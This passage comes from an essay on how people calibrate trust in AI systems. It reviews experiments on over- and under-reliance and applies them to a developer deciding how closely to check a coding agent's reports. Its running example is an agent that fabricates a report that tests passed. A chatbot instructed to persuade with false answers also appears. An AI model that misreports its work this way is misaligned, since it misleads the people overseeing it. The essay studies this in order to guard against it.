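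The 67% is also a warning, because the chatbot's good record made its next false claim more persuasive. In the same way, 20 accurate test reports would make a fabricated one easier to believe. The participants had some reason to believe the chatbot, since they had just learned that two of their own confident answers were wrong.

In an earlier experiment without feedback, Jones and colleagues' participants thought the chatbot that was always wrong had made more errors than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet it persuaded them on the last question about as often (89% of the time against 90%). *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates three ways in which calibration can fail: a person's stated belief may not change, may change too little, or may change while the person keeps relying on the AI as before. Jones and colleagues' result looks like the third.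 A developer may likewise say that she no longer trusts an agent's test reports but still rely on them when she decides to merge code.

The chatbot was instructed to persuade, which makes it a harder test than an ordinary work report. But the students only had to judge its advice, while a developer usually has other work to do.

### Giving up a good adviser

A few bad errors can also make people trust an AI too little. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a betting game in which participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. The score was normally a good guide, but for one group the AI gave five wrong answers with high confidence after the first ten questions, and then the scores became reliable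 again.

Even after the AI had recovered completely, the group that had seen five bad answers bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw them. They also judged the AI correctly less often (78% of the time against 89%), and their earnings grew by 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. A single confidently wrong answer did not significantly reduce bets, but three did.

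In exploratory results from *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people whose performance on a prediction task had just suffered because they relied on an AI trusted it less on the next task and did worse. Teams in a question-answering contest, described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), erred slightly on the side of distrust. They missed 3.9% of their chances to take correct advice from an AI, and abandoned a correct answer because of wrong advice 1.7% of the time. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the share of missed chances rose to 64.5%. A developer who already believes her code works may be just as slow to doubt an assistant's report that the tests passed.

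Other experiments suggest that people adjust in the right direction but not far enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed at one, three or five of ten diagrams. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate they saw, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts, which may explain some of their caution. But their bids fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20, which Lee and See would call poor resolution.

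Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured the shortfall in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They asked 240 participants to estimate an AI's accuracy after each of its answers, then compared the changes with a Bayesian benchmark much like the running count. The estimates moved about half as far as the benchmark. A developer who updated the same way after the fabrication would lower her estimate from 95.5% to 93.4% instead of 91.3%. She would still be right to start checking, but she would also raise her estimate too little after the true claims that followed.

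### One kind of claim or the whole agent

A developer who catches a fabricated test report could come to distrust only the agent's test reports, or everything it writes. In the older research that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered people's trust in that controller but not in similar controllers that worked independently. People could also learn to trust a machine with a consistent fault once they had a way of coping with it, and a small unpredictable fault reduced trust more than a large constant one.

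When an AI system does many jobs, distrust in one spreads to others. When Dhuliawala and colleagues limited the confident errors to either maths or trivia questions, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. Biswas and colleagues' simulated AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants who believed it was 10 points more accurate at the end of one task began the next, unrelated task expecting it to be about 3 points more accurate. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

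One large study seems to have found otherwise. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected nearly 19,000 judgements about how a model's answer to one question affects people's expectations for another. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer had no effect. The results are compatible if a single answer changes little but an impression formed over ten or more answers carries over. The separate controllers may also have been easier to tell apart than the abilities of one chatbot. A coding agent puts all its claims into one message in one voice, which probably encourages users to form a single overall judgement.

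After a coding agent fabricates a test report, it is sensible for the developer to put less trust in its other reports about its own checks, even on unrelated tasks, because one habit could make them all false. The fabrication has less bearing on claims the developer can confirm in the code itself. Biswas and colleagues, by contrast, treat any carry-over of trust between unrelated tasks as a departure from rationality.

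Splitting claims into more kinds leaves less evidence about each kind. If the 20 checked claims include five of each of four kinds, the running count gives each kind an expected reliability of only 6/7, or 85.7%. She would need 72 checks, taking six hours, to lower the chance of a false claim to 5% for all four kinds, compared with 18 checks and an hour and a half for a single count. Two counts, one for claims about the agent's own checks and one for claims about what is visible in the code, may be a reasonable compromise.

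Developers may not even adjust their trust in a claim to the stakes. *From Preventive to Reactive* reports that 15 professionals, interviewed and observed at work, gave similar trust to boilerplate (standard, reusable code) and to security-critical code. Even if an agent were equally reliable at both, a security flaw does far more harm, so security-critical code deserves more checking.

### The cost of lasting distrust

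A developer who never trusts the agent again avoids most of these calculations, but she wastes time checking true claims. Suppose the agent makes 20 claims a day that she could check, with the same times as above. If 99% of its claims are true, each check takes 5 minutes and saves one on average, so checking everything wastes 80 minutes a day. If only 80% are true, each unchecked claim loses her 20 minutes on average, 15 more than a check takes, so checking nothing wastes 300 minutes a day. With these numbers, misplaced trust wastes nearly four times as much time as misplaced distrust. That favours checking closely after a fabrication, but 80 minutes a day is too much to keep losing once the evidence has improved.

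*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI. Workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much, and more of their work suffers in quality. Workers who underestimate it are less exposed to this problem, but they do more by hand and lose some of the gains from delegating.

Distrust can also keep the developer from finding out that she is wrong to distrust the agent. Lee and See explain that people rarely use a system they distrust, so they see little of how it performs and have no reason to trust it more. A developer who keeps using the agent after a fabrication, but checks its work more, will learn whether it has improved.

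Checking everything carefully for months is unrealistic. Lee and See describe experiments in which people caught almost every failure of an automated system when watching it was their only task, but missed many when the system was highly reliable and they had other work. In one study, doing the automated task by hand for ten minutes made people substantially better at spotting later failures.

Checking occasional claims thoroughly is therefore a better long-term policy than glancing at every claim. Once the chance of a false claim is below her threshold, the developer could check one claim in ten, which would take half a minute per claim when averaged over all claims. If a new model then made a fifth of the agent's claims false, she would find a false one after about 50 claims on average, or two and a half days' work. She should choose the claims at random, because if she checks only those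 that look doubtful, she will tend to miss fabrications that are stated confidently.
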